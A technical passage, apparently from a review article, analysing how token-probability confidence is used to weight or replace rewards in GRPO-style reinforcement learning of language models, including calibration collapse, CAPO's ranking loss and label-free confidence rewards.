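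Their replacement, GCPO, converts the answers to vectors and measures disagreement in one of two ways. Cosine dispersion, $\mathrm{CD}$, is the average distance between pairs of answers, and barycentric transport is the average distance of the clusters from a common centre. GCPO reduces the update when disagreement is large and increases it when the rewards are spread out:

$$\hat A_i=A_i\,\big(1-\alpha_G\,\mathrm{CD}^2\big)\big(1+\alpha_G\,\mathrm{RD}\big),\qquad \alpha_G=\frac{\alpha}{\log G}$$

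$\mathrm{RD}$ is the total distance of the rewards from their mean, divided by its maximum possible value. With $\alpha=0.6$, which worked well in the paper's ablation, a group of eight responses split evenly between a correct answer and an unrelated wrong one gives factors of 0.93 and 1.29. Together they increase the update by 20%, whereas SEED-GRPO would shrink it.

In spite of the paper's title, semantic entropy did not fail in its question-answering experiments. The table gives F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

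| F1 (%) | GRPO | With semantic entropy | GCPO, cosine | GCPO, transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 67.0 | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 50.0 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| Qasper (research papers) | 20.5 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 24.4 |

Semantic entropy already gives most of the improvement on the first two tasks. In mathematics, GCPO scored 74.7% on MATH-500, against 68.5% for semantic entropy in the same set-up. However, the earlier SEED-GRPO paper reported 75.4% for its full method and 74.2% for Dr. GRPO, which uses no uncertainty signal.

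Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each score tracked the variance of the gradient. On MATH problems, the rank correlation was 0.41 for semantic entropy and 0.61 for barycentric transport. On the harder OlympiadBench, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.15, so barycentric transport lost its advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sound solutions to hard problems can look very different from one another, while a failed solution may differ from a successful one at only one critical step.

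### Where the two policies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the methods are sorted by what they weight:

| Method | Weights | Effect on an uncertain success | Effect on a confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCAS, SCARL and similar methods | Responses within a group | Generally larger update | Larger penalty |
| Advantage Reweighting | Tokens | Smaller update on its improbable tokens | Little change |
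| TACO | Tokens in correct responses | Smaller update on very surprising tokens | No change |
| CAPO's filter | Responses, by fixed limits | No update if perplexity is above 2.5 | No penalty if perplexity is below 1.05 |
| SEED-GRPO | Prompts | Same factor as the rest of the group | Same factor as the rest of the group |

SEED-GRPO is compatible with weighting inside a group, because its factor is the same for all responses to a prompt and leaves their relative weights unchanged. It also restores the information about the prompt's overall uncertainty that standardising discards. The two approaches treat hard prompts differently. If a model gives seven different wrong answers and one right one, a within-group method may reinforce the right answer more strongly, while SEED-GRPO reduces the update most. If the seven wrong answers are identical, SEED-GRPO reduces the update less, which fits the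 aim of correcting entrenched mistakes.

Training can also combine token weights with response weights. Using the exponential response weight with Advantage Reweighting at $\alpha=0.3$ would still favour the uncertain success in the example group, while favouring the probable tokens within each response. If the tokens within each response were equally probable, the ratio between the weights of the two successes would fall from 1.70 to 1.53, because the two methods partly cancel.

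These methods conflict more with those of the previous section over entropy, because reducing the reinforcement of rare tokens in correct responses tends to concentrate the distribution, which the earlier methods try to prevent. TACO had lower entropy than the other methods in its comparison, but its entropy was stable, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising when Lou and colleagues doubled the length of training, while GRPO's plateaued and then declined.

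CAPO's filter conflicts most directly with giving uncertain responses more weight, because it gives zero weight to some of the responses that this approach weights most. The filter measures confidence with the base model and fixed limits, while most of the other methods use the current policy and compare responses within a group, so the two measures can disagree. CAPO itself combines both approaches, with a sharp boundary between them. It can give a correct response with a base-model perplexity of 2.4 extra weight for being uncertain, but it discards one with a perplexity of 2.6.

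## How reinforcement learning weakens the link between confidence and correctness

Most of these weights are computed from the probabilities of the model being trained, so each update also changes the probabilities used to weight the next one. Experiments with GRPO mostly show that the model becomes more confident in nearly everything it writes, and that its confidence becomes a poorer guide to which responses are correct.

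### The shrinking gap between right and wrong responses

Dai and colleagues tracked the average perplexity of correct and wrong responses in each training batch of a 4-billion-parameter model. Early in ordinary GRPO training, correct responses had lower perplexity than wrong ones. This gap then shrank and vanished, which they call calibration collapse. When they added CDE's bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

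Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, found something similar in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. They sorted questions by difficulty and compared the mean token log-probabilities of responses before training and after 240 steps of GRPO. After training, token probabilities were close to 1 for both correct and wrong responses.

Batch averages can mislead because they mix easy and hard questions, and because the perplexity gap between correct and incorrect responses can shrink while their ranking stays the same. For example, two responses with mean NLLs of 0.30 and 0.50 have perplexities of 1.35 and 1.65. If training cuts both NLLs to a tenth, the perplexities become 1.03 and 1.05, but the model is still more confident in the first response. CDE's bonus keeps entropy higher, so it would preserve a visible gap even if it had no effect on the ranking.

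Wang and colleagues, who introduced CAPO, avoided both problems by computing an AUROC for each question separately and averaging the results. During both GRPO and GSPO training, accuracy on the test problems rose while this AUROC steadily fell. CDE and two other methods gave only limited improvements in AUROC, with slight declines on some tests, so the gap that Dai and colleagues preserved may not mean much better ranking. AUROC can be computed only for questions with both correct and wrong responses. As a model improves, it starts to solve some questions every time and others for the first time, so the average covers a changing set of questions.

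### GRPO as a linear ranking loss

Wang and colleagues explain the decline by rewriting the GRPO gradient as a comparison between pairs of responses. Let $\ell_i=-\bar u_i$ be the mean token log-probability of response $i$. Without the division by the standard deviation, and before the clip has any effect, the update is

$$\frac1G\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\ell_i=\frac1{G^2}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)\,(\nabla\ell_i-\nabla\ell_j).$$

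Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing to the update. Each remaining pair has a correct and a wrong response, and the update widens the gap $d=\ell_{\text{correct}}-\ell_{\text{wrong}}$. This is gradient descent on a loss of $-d$ per pair, which gives every pair equal weight whether or not the model already ranks it correctly.

AUROC depends only on the sign of each pair's gap $d$, so a lower linear loss does not always mean a better ranking. Suppose two pairs have gaps of +0.5 and −0.1. The total loss is −0.4 and the AUROC is 0.5. Widening the first gap to +1.0 lowers the loss to −0.9 but leaves the AUROC at 0.5. Raising the second gap to +0.1 instead lowers the loss only to −0.6 but raises the AUROC to 1.

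In the formal version of this argument, a loss is consistent with AUROC if minimizing it always maximizes AUROC. To show that the linear loss is inconsistent, Wang and colleagues multiply every score by an ever larger constant, which lowers the loss without limit but never changes the ranking. A language model's log-probabilities can't be scaled this way. Doubling them all would turn a token probability of 0.5 into 0.25 and lower all the alternatives too, so the probabilities would no longer add up to 1. The two-pair example doesn't need such scaling, so it still shows that GRPO doesn't guarantee better ranking, but not that GRPO makes ranking worse.

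### The step that the theorem skips

The theorem states that the GRPO gradient equals the gradient of an expected ranking objective. To get there, Wang and colleagues move the gradient outside an expectation over sampled responses. This is valid only if the distribution of responses doesn't depend on the parameters, but the policy itself generates them. Write $f=(\ell_1-\ell_2)(r_1-r_2)$ for two sampled responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. The full derivative is

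$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla f]+\mathbb{E}\big[f\,\nabla\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\big],$$

and the theorem omits the second term, which accounts for the change in what the model samples.

The omission can reverse the direction. Take a model with two possible one-token responses, a correct one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$. The GRPO gradient is proportional to $\nabla p$, so it always raises $p$. The expected ranking objective is

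$$\mathbb{E}[f]=2p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f]=2\Big[1+(1-2p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big]\nabla p.$$

The bracketed term turns negative once $p$ exceeds about 0.82. At $p=0.9$ it is −0.76, so GRPO's update points in the opposite direction from the gradient of the objective it supposedly follows.

The equality holds for a fixed batch of responses, so the theorem correctly describes a single update, but not what GRPO optimises over a whole run.

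The omitted effect may better explain the decline. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.4, the correct one with probability 0.3, and 300 other wrong answers with probability 0.001 each. If all responses are equally long, mean NLL ranks them by probability, and the correct answer ranks above 43% of the wrong answers that the model samples. Suppose training then sharpens the distribution by squaring every probability and rescaling. Accuracy rises from 30% to 36%, and the answers' ranking doesn't change. But the model now rarely samples the 300 less likely wrong answers, so nearly every wrong answer it gives is the one that outranks the correct answer, and the AUROC falls to nearly zero. Wang and colleagues mention a sharpened distribution as the practical cause, but their theorem doesn't include this effect.

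### CAPO's logistic advantage

CAPO replaces the linear loss with a logistic one, $\log(1+e^{-d/\tau})$, which is consistent with AUROC. Its slope is proportional to $-\sigma(-d/\tau)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The slope is steep when the wrong response has the higher log-probability and flattens as the correct response moves ahead. Collecting the terms that contain each response gives its advantage:

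$$\tilde A_i=\begin{cases}\ \ \displaystyle\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\sigma\!\Big(\frac{\bar u_i-\bar u_j}{\tau}\Big) & \text{if } i \text{ is correct}\\[2ex] -\displaystyle\sum_{j\ \text{correct}}\sigma\!\Big(\frac{\bar u_j-\bar u_i}{\tau}\Big) & \text{if } i \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Uncertain successes and confident errors get the largest weights. Each pair raises one member's advantage by the same amount as it lowers the other's, so the advantages sum to zero without separate normalisation.

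In the example group used earlier, CAPO at $\tau=0.5$ (its setting for the 7-billion-parameter model) comes close to the exponential weight with $\lambda=0.2$:

| Response | 1, correct | 2, wrong | 3, wrong | 4, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token NLL | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| GRPO | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Exponential weight | +0.81 | −1.11 | −1.00 | +1.38 |
| CAPO, without its filter | +0.85 | −1.14 | −1.05 | +1.34 |

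If all four NLLs were equal, every sigmoid would be 0.5 and CAPO would reproduce the GRPO row. CAPO is therefore another outcome-conditioned weight, derived from a ranking loss instead of an argument about exploration. Its derivation also treats the sampled responses as fixed, so the case for CAPO depends on its experiments. Consistency doesn't guarantee the result of a full CAPO run, just as inconsistency doesn't for GRPO.

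Wang and colleagues trained two mathematics models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 problems, sampling eight answers per problem. On AIME 2025, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO, and the larger model's was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. The larger model trained with GRPO was therefore barely better than chance at ranking its own answers to a problem. CAPO's accuracy was comparable to GRPO's or better.

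AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, fewer have both right and wrong responses, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. But the AUROC also improved on the other five test sets for both models. Adding CAPO's filter for lucky guesses and near misses to plain GRPO did not raise the AUROC, so the improvement comes from the new advantage. CAPO also scored five percentage points above GRPO with each model, or about three of 60 problems, in the confidence-weighted vote where CDE had done poorly.

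### Stated probabilities and the standard deviation

A model can also write down how likely something is. This stated probability has no fixed relation to the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that express it. For example, a model can write "60%" while giving those tokens a probability of 0.99.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied stated probabilities for events whose outcome is partly random. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency across bins.

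The first test used a minimal model that could only choose a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each of 20 categories of question. GRPO drove the number to 0.01 in categories where the true probability was below one half, and to 0.99 where it was above. In the second test, a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells.

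| | Simulated events, ECE | Simulated events, AUROC | Gene experiments, ECE | Gene experiments, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Removing the division by the group's standard deviation was enough to fix the forecasts. The AUROC here measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't.

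Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favour overconfident forecasts. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half the responses in a group forecast 0.7 while the other half forecast 0.9. The 0.9 forecast beats the group's mean reward by 0.126 if the event happens and falls short by 0.549 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is $0.7\times0.126-0.3\times0.549=-0.077$, so training should discourage it. But in each case the standard deviation of the group's rewards equals the size of that difference, so the division turns the advantages into +1 and −1. Their average is $0.7-0.3=+0.4$, and training favours the 0.9 forecast. The division has removed the larger penalty for a confident forecast that fails. The same calculation favours 0.99 over 0.9.

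This mechanism can't explain the decline in CAPO's experiments. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it doesn't change how the group's responses are treated relative to one another. Wang and colleagues also left the division out of their GRPO baseline, and the baseline's AUROC still fell.

Even when training rewards calibration, a model's stated confidence may not get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a penalty for the squared difference between its stated confidence and the correctness of its answer. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. Before training, the model rarely stated a confidence below 0.5, and reinforcement learning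 can only reinforce values that the model samples. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, while average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### Why confidence rises even in wrong answers

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes the problem to the reward, which depends only on correctness, so nothing in the objective discourages confident errors. This is true of stated confidence but too strong for token probabilities. GRPO does lower the probability of wrong responses in every group that also contains correct ones, but it gives confident and hesitant errors the same penalty.

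Errors on hard problems often go unpenalized. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight responses in a group fail in 66% of cases, and every advantage is then zero. Training on other problems can still make the model more confident in general. This could explain the overlap in batch averages, but it less easily explains the decline in CAPO's AUROC, which covers only problems that the model sometimes solves.

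Zhou and colleagues attribute rising confidence to the clip, which they say preserves increases in probability but cuts off large decreases. But with the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a log-probability can fall by 0.22 and rise by only 0.18 before the gradient vanishes, so the clip cuts off increases sooner than decreases. Bereket and Leskovec also found that very different clipping limits made almost no difference to stated probabilities, though the same may not hold for token probabilities.

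Without an entropy term, the training objective allows a policy to put all its probability on a single correct response but does not require it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that every policy with the highest possible accuracy does this, and they argue that overconfidence therefore follows from the objective itself. Their appendix contradicts this by showing that any distribution over correct responses is equally good. The feedback loop described earlier, in which probable tokens are sampled and reinforced more often, is a more convincing cause of overconfidence.

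### Calibration before and after training

Ma and colleagues also provide some of the most direct measurements, from an 8-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO. The mathematics scores are averages over five tests and the programming scores over three:

| Before → after GRPO | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.776 → 0.749 |
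| Mathematics, stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Programming, type of confidence not specified | 44.2% → 51.4% | 0.339 → 0.287 | 0.698 → 0.767 |

(For token probabilities in mathematics, the paper's summary row gives 0.248 for the second ECE and 0.796 for the first AUROC, but neither matches the average of its five test scores.)

In mathematics, ECE improved but AUROC generally worsened. ECE can improve just because accuracy does. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.98 and its accuracy rises from 49% to 60%, the ECE falls from 0.49 to 0.38, even though right and wrong answers still get the same confidence. AUROC improved on all three programming tests and, for token probabilities, rose slightly on one of the five mathematics tests, so reinforcement learning does not always weaken the ranking. These AUROCs seem to pool different questions, so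 they partly reflect differences in difficulty.

On AIME 2024, average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The paper defines this confidence as the probability of the whole response, but values this high are plausible only for a per-token average. It also reports that overconfidence in mathematics rose from 0.312 to 0.362, as measured by a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that includes only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This increase is hard to interpret because the reported score is larger than ECE, which that definition makes impossible.

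The paper's theoretical result is that raising accuracy conflicts with reducing calibration error when a model is overconfident. If correct responses tend to be the confident ones, a training step that makes them more likely also raises average confidence. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed when it computes the change in calibration error, even though the same step raises accuracy. Under the proof's natural gradient, confidence rises at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(r,\phi)$, where $\phi$ is a response's confidence, and accuracy rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(r)$. With the AIME 2024 values from before training, the rate is at most 0.035 for confidence and 0.20 for accuracy. The gap between them therefore narrows, which agrees with the falling ECE in the table.

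*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) measured only the probability of the final answer token. GRPO lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the smallest model on a set of commonsense questions, ECE fell from 29.9% to 24.4% while accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, both before and after training, its average confidence rose from 97.4% to 98.1%, so the drop in ECE came entirely from higher accuracy.

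In this case the model was overconfident before training, when it gave the answer token a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of sampled responses. Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the reasoning in some responses with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The answer token evidently repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, and GRPO had almost no responses with lower confidence to reinforce.

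Some models' token probabilities still carry useful information about correctness after extensive training. In *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 512 responses to each AIME 2025 problem from four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the average NLL of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which is high when one token dominates. Between the first and last tenths of a response, confidence rose in correct responses, but rose less or fell in wrong ones. They suggest that GRPO causes this pattern, because correct responses reach the same answer in different ways and training reinforces the ending they share. This explanation remains a guess because they have no measurements from before reinforcement learning. But the pattern shows that averaging over a whole response can hide information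 in a trained model's probabilities.

### Weighting by a signal that drifts

As training proceeds, the NLLs get smaller, the differences between them shrink, and those differences may predict correctness less well. Each change affects the weights differently.

A method that uses NLL on a fixed scale has less effect as NLLs shrink. Average confidences of 0.88 and 0.98 correspond to mean NLLs of roughly 0.13 and 0.02, so CDE's bonus, measured before GRPO standardises the rewards, would shrink to about a sixth of its size. In the example group, dividing every NLL by ten turns CAPO's advantages into +0.99, −1.01, −1.00 and +1.03, which are almost the same as plain GRPO's. A group-standardised weight keeps its full effect, because standardising rescales the smaller differences to their original size.

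Outcome-conditioned weights don't need the NLL to predict correctness, because the verifier determines which responses to reinforce. A weaker link between the two therefore does them limited harm. If more wrong responses become confident, these weights penalise more of them heavily, which counteracts the drift towards confident errors. A weight that favours confident successes lacks this correction, because it reinforces the responses that are already the most probable and sharpens the distribution further. Once the NLL mostly reflects phrasing, however, much of the effect of an outcome-conditioned weight is to reward unusual wording.

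The best strength for a weight may therefore change during training, but most of the methods described here fix it in advance. A trainer could track how well NLL separates correct from wrong responses with almost no extra computation, because each mixed group already contains the NLLs and the verifier's labels. A group with four correct and four wrong responses gives 16 pairs, so 100 such groups give 1,600, enough for a fairly stable within-question AUROC at every step. However, CAPO optimises something close to this AUROC, so the trainer would need to measure it on held-out problems to tell whether the model's confidence has become more informative in general.

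## Using confidence in place of a check on the answer

With the weights described so far, the verifier determines the direction of each update. Since 2025, researchers have also tried training without a verifier, using the model's confidence as the reward. This method needs no answer key, so it could in principle use any prompt, but it rewards a wrong answer as much as a correct one given with the same confidence.

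In the example group from earlier sections, the mean NLLs are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and only the first and last responses are correct. If the reward is minus the mean NLL, GRPO's standardisation gives advantages of +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training then raises the probability of the second response, which is confident but wrong, and lowers that of the fourth, which is uncertain but correct. The advantages would be the same if all four answers were wrong, whereas a weighted verified reward would then produce no update.

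### Two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the reward for an answer is its log-probability. The rewards are −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B. Their probability-weighted average is −0.67, and subtracting it gives advantages of +0.16 for A and −0.24 for B. Training therefore makes A more likely and B less likely, whichever is correct.

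In a GRPO group with six As and four Bs, standardising turns these advantages into +0.82 and −1.22. A verifier that accepted A and rejected B would produce the same values. GRPO with this reward therefore trains the model as if its most probable answer were known to be correct.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, analyse such rewards with the natural policy gradient described earlier. When $r=\log\pi$, its multiplier $e^{\eta r}$ equals $\pi^{\eta}$, so the update gives

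$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi(y)^{1+\eta}.$$

For a single choice between answers, this has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. With $\eta=1$, three updates raise the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to other rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, and concludes that they all sharpen the model's initial distribution.

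Sharpening can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model splits its samples 60/40 between two answers on every question in a test, and the more likely answer is right on 70% of the questions while the other is right on the rest. Accuracy starts at 54% and reaches 70% once the model always gives the more likely answer. If that answer is right on only 40% of the questions, accuracy falls from 48% to 40%. Coverage falls in both cases. Before training, eight samples include the less likely answer 98% of the time, so the model can solve nearly every question within eight attempts. After training, it can solve only the questions where the answer it already favored was right.

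Zhang and colleagues prove that rewarding the mean token log-probability lowers entropy, but their proof assumes that this reward rises with the log-probability of the whole response. That assumption can fail when responses differ in length. As an earlier example showed, a long response can have a lower mean NLL than a short one and still be far less probable. In that case, the reward favours the longer response and may not reduce the entropy of whole responses.

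### Early gains without labels

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained models without labels on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 programming prompts. One version rewarded the summed log-probability of a response, and another rewarded low token entropy. For comparison, they also trained with verified answers, using GRPO and RLOO, a method similar to GRPO whose baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses in the group.

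| Average score (%) | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Programming, 7B model | Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| RLOO, verified answers | 43.9 | 27.5 | 25.6 |
| GRPO, verified answers | 42.1 | 25.4 | – |
| Log-probability as reward | 41.6 | 26.4 | 20.5 |
| Low entropy as reward | 42.9 | 27.0 | 19.9 |

Confidence rewards improved the Qwen model nearly as much as verified answers did. With Llama, they achieved at most about 15% of the improvement that verified answers did. They also did almost nothing for a Qwen model that had to predict a person's values from that person's statements, raising accuracy from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. Agarwal and colleagues say that the method assumes confidence is a guide to correctness, and that it fails when this isn't true. They also used a validation set to decide when to stop training, so labelled answers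 probably still influenced the results somewhat.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the verified reward in GRPO with a score called self-certainty. This score is the confidence measure of UCAS minus a constant, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with Intuitor for one pass through 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset raised its score on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with verified answers. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 8.5%.

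They also tried averaging Intuitor's advantages with those of ordinary GRPO. In the example group, using negative mean NLL in place of self-certainty, the averages would be +1.03, −0.23, −0.50 and −0.30. Training would then discourage the uncertain response that the verifier accepted. The averaged version scored 81.7% on GSM8K, compared with 83.6% for GRPO alone. Training for one pass with Intuitor and then one with GRPO worked better, scoring 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with GRPO.

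### The decline that follows

Zhang and colleagues trained on the same 7,500 problems for longer and tested the models every 20 steps. One of their rewards is exactly minus the mean token NLL, although they call it trajectory-level entropy. It produced these scores on MATH-500:

| Accuracy (%) after step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
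| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 49.4 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | collapsed | | | |

Only the specialised mathematics model was still improving at step 80. The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start, and its base version collapsed within 20 steps, with huge gradients and a sudden drop in response length.

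Self-certainty worked for longer on that base model, raising accuracy to 58.3% at step 20, but by step 80 accuracy had fallen to 45.4%, below where it started. This seems to conflict with the 61.2% that Intuitor reached after 58 steps with the same reward and model. Zhao and colleagues lowered the learning rate over those 58 steps, which may have ended training before accuracy could decline. However, they also report a run of two passes in which performance stayed near its peak with Intuitor but declined with an entropy reward, so the two papers disagree about how stable self-certainty is.

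He et al. found the same rise and fall with every internal reward they tested. They attribute the timing to the model's prior (how well its initial confidence matches correctness) and say engineering choices matter little. But Zhao et al. prevented the decline in a 7-billion-parameter model by cutting the learning rate to a third, so these choices can matter, at least in a run of limited length.

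Much of the early gain comes from finishing the answer properly. Zhang and colleagues sorted the MATH-500 responses of the 3-billion-parameter base model, trained with self-certainty, by correctness and by whether the answer was in the required box:

| Training step | 0 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

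The official score rose by 28 answers in the first 20 steps, but the model didn't find any more right answers than before. It then lost 28 of them in the next 20 steps. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers. Its table has swapped the two.)

Qwen3-1.7B's responses to a polynomial division question show how this happens. Before training, the model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, and then kept checking and rephrasing it until it ran out of tokens. After 40 steps with an entropy reward, it derived the remainder and stopped. After 80 steps, it set up the final sum correctly but combined the x terms into −5x instead of −13x, and gave the wrong answer without checking it.

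Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from underconfidence to overconfidence. As evidence, they report that the frequency of words such as "wait", "but" and "check" in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps of training with self-certainty. A drop in these words does not fully explain the loss of accuracy, because Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 57.1% to 52.2% between steps 20 and 80, while the frequency was 0.044 at both steps.

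The two-answer example doesn't fully explain the results either. Both Zhao's and Zhang's groups tested their models with greedy decoding. Sharpening a next-token distribution doesn't change which token is most likely, so sharpening alone would not change a greedy response. Training must also have changed which tokens were most likely.

### How much depends on the starting model

Zhang and colleagues argue that models with high initial entropy benefit most. They tested this by averaging the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then training each blend with self-certainty. The base model (entropy 0.81) and a blend with 15% of the tuned model (0.49) improved clearly. A blend with 20% (0.44) and the tuned model itself (0.38) improved little or not at all. But blending also changes how well a model follows the required format, so the gains may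 have depended less on high entropy than on how much bad formatting was left to correct.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports more favourable results for an entropy reward, which improved instruction-tuned models of several families and sizes. The largest gains were in mathematics models that had scored at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. This fits the formatting explanation, although models that already followed instructions well also improved.

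An early gain is weak evidence that confidence tracks correctness, because training a model to be less confident can produce one too. In Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, raising entropy, with no reward for right answers, improved the MATH-500 result of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model by 27.4%. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from lowering entropy with one unlabelled example and about ten updates. The researchers had pretrained the 7-billion-parameter model on strictly decontaminated data, so memorised test answers are an unlikely explanation. Ten updates on one example can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so they probably bring out abilities it already had.

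However, not every update helps. When Zhao and colleagues gave responses random rewards of 0 or 1, their 3-billion-parameter model performed much worse.

### Voting and outcome masking

Many label-free methods reward agreement between responses instead of token probabilities. The simplest treats a group's most common final answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to each response that matches it. In the two-answer example, A is the most common answer in 71% of groups of seven, and B in 29%. Training still favours A on average, but whether a response earns a reward depends on the other responses sampled in its group.

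In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed one correct and one wrong response to a prompt in 100 different groups of 16. Under four label-free rewards, the advantage of the same response often changed sign from group to group. Under a verified reward, the correct response never had a negative advantage and the wrong one never had a positive one. Their method draws extra responses, forms many possible groups from them and uses each response's expected advantage. This removes the variation caused by group sampling but not the bias in the reward, so when the reward is higher for a wrong answer, averaging over groups makes the training signal more consistently wrong.

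*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stud“how voting leads to collapse.” A model can achieve perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question. In the paper's experiments, the number of different final answers per batch shrank rapidly as accuracy fell, until the model gave one answer across entire batches. At that point all the responses in a group earn the same reward and have zero advantage, so the reward can't reverse the collapse.

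OM-GRPO still computes the reward from the final answers, but masks the outcome by blocking gradients at the answer tokens inside the box, so training acts directly only on the reasoning and formatting. The reward is the share of the group that gave the same answer, plus 1 if the program can parse the answer. When a group has only two different answers, the share gives the same advantages as a majority vote after standardisation, so it can help only when there are three or more. To estimate the shares better, the model is also given pairs of its own solutions and generates a short final answer for each pair, which adds votes with little extra computation.

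The table gives averages over nine tests of mathematics, programming, following instructions and general knowledge:

| Average score (%) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Low entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| OM-GRPO | 35.2 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
| Verified answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

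OM-GRPO scores within 0.7 points of training with verified answers on all three models. The comparison gives the other label-free methods an advantage, because Ye and colleagues used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint from any run that later collapsed. Someone without labelled answers couldn't do this, so OM-GRPO's stability may matter more in practice than its lead in the table.

Masking does not determine which answer is right, so if most responses contain the same mistake, OM-GRPO reinforces the reasoning that led to it. A solution also often states its result just before the box. Gradients still flow through those unmasked tokens, so a model could in principle learn to write the same conclusion there for every question.

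### Other ways to avoid collapse

He et al. found that training on a small dataset avoided collapse, even when the model initially preferred a wrong answer to every problem. This is probably because sharpening a few answers leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. They consider confidence rewards useful for test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the problems it has to solve.

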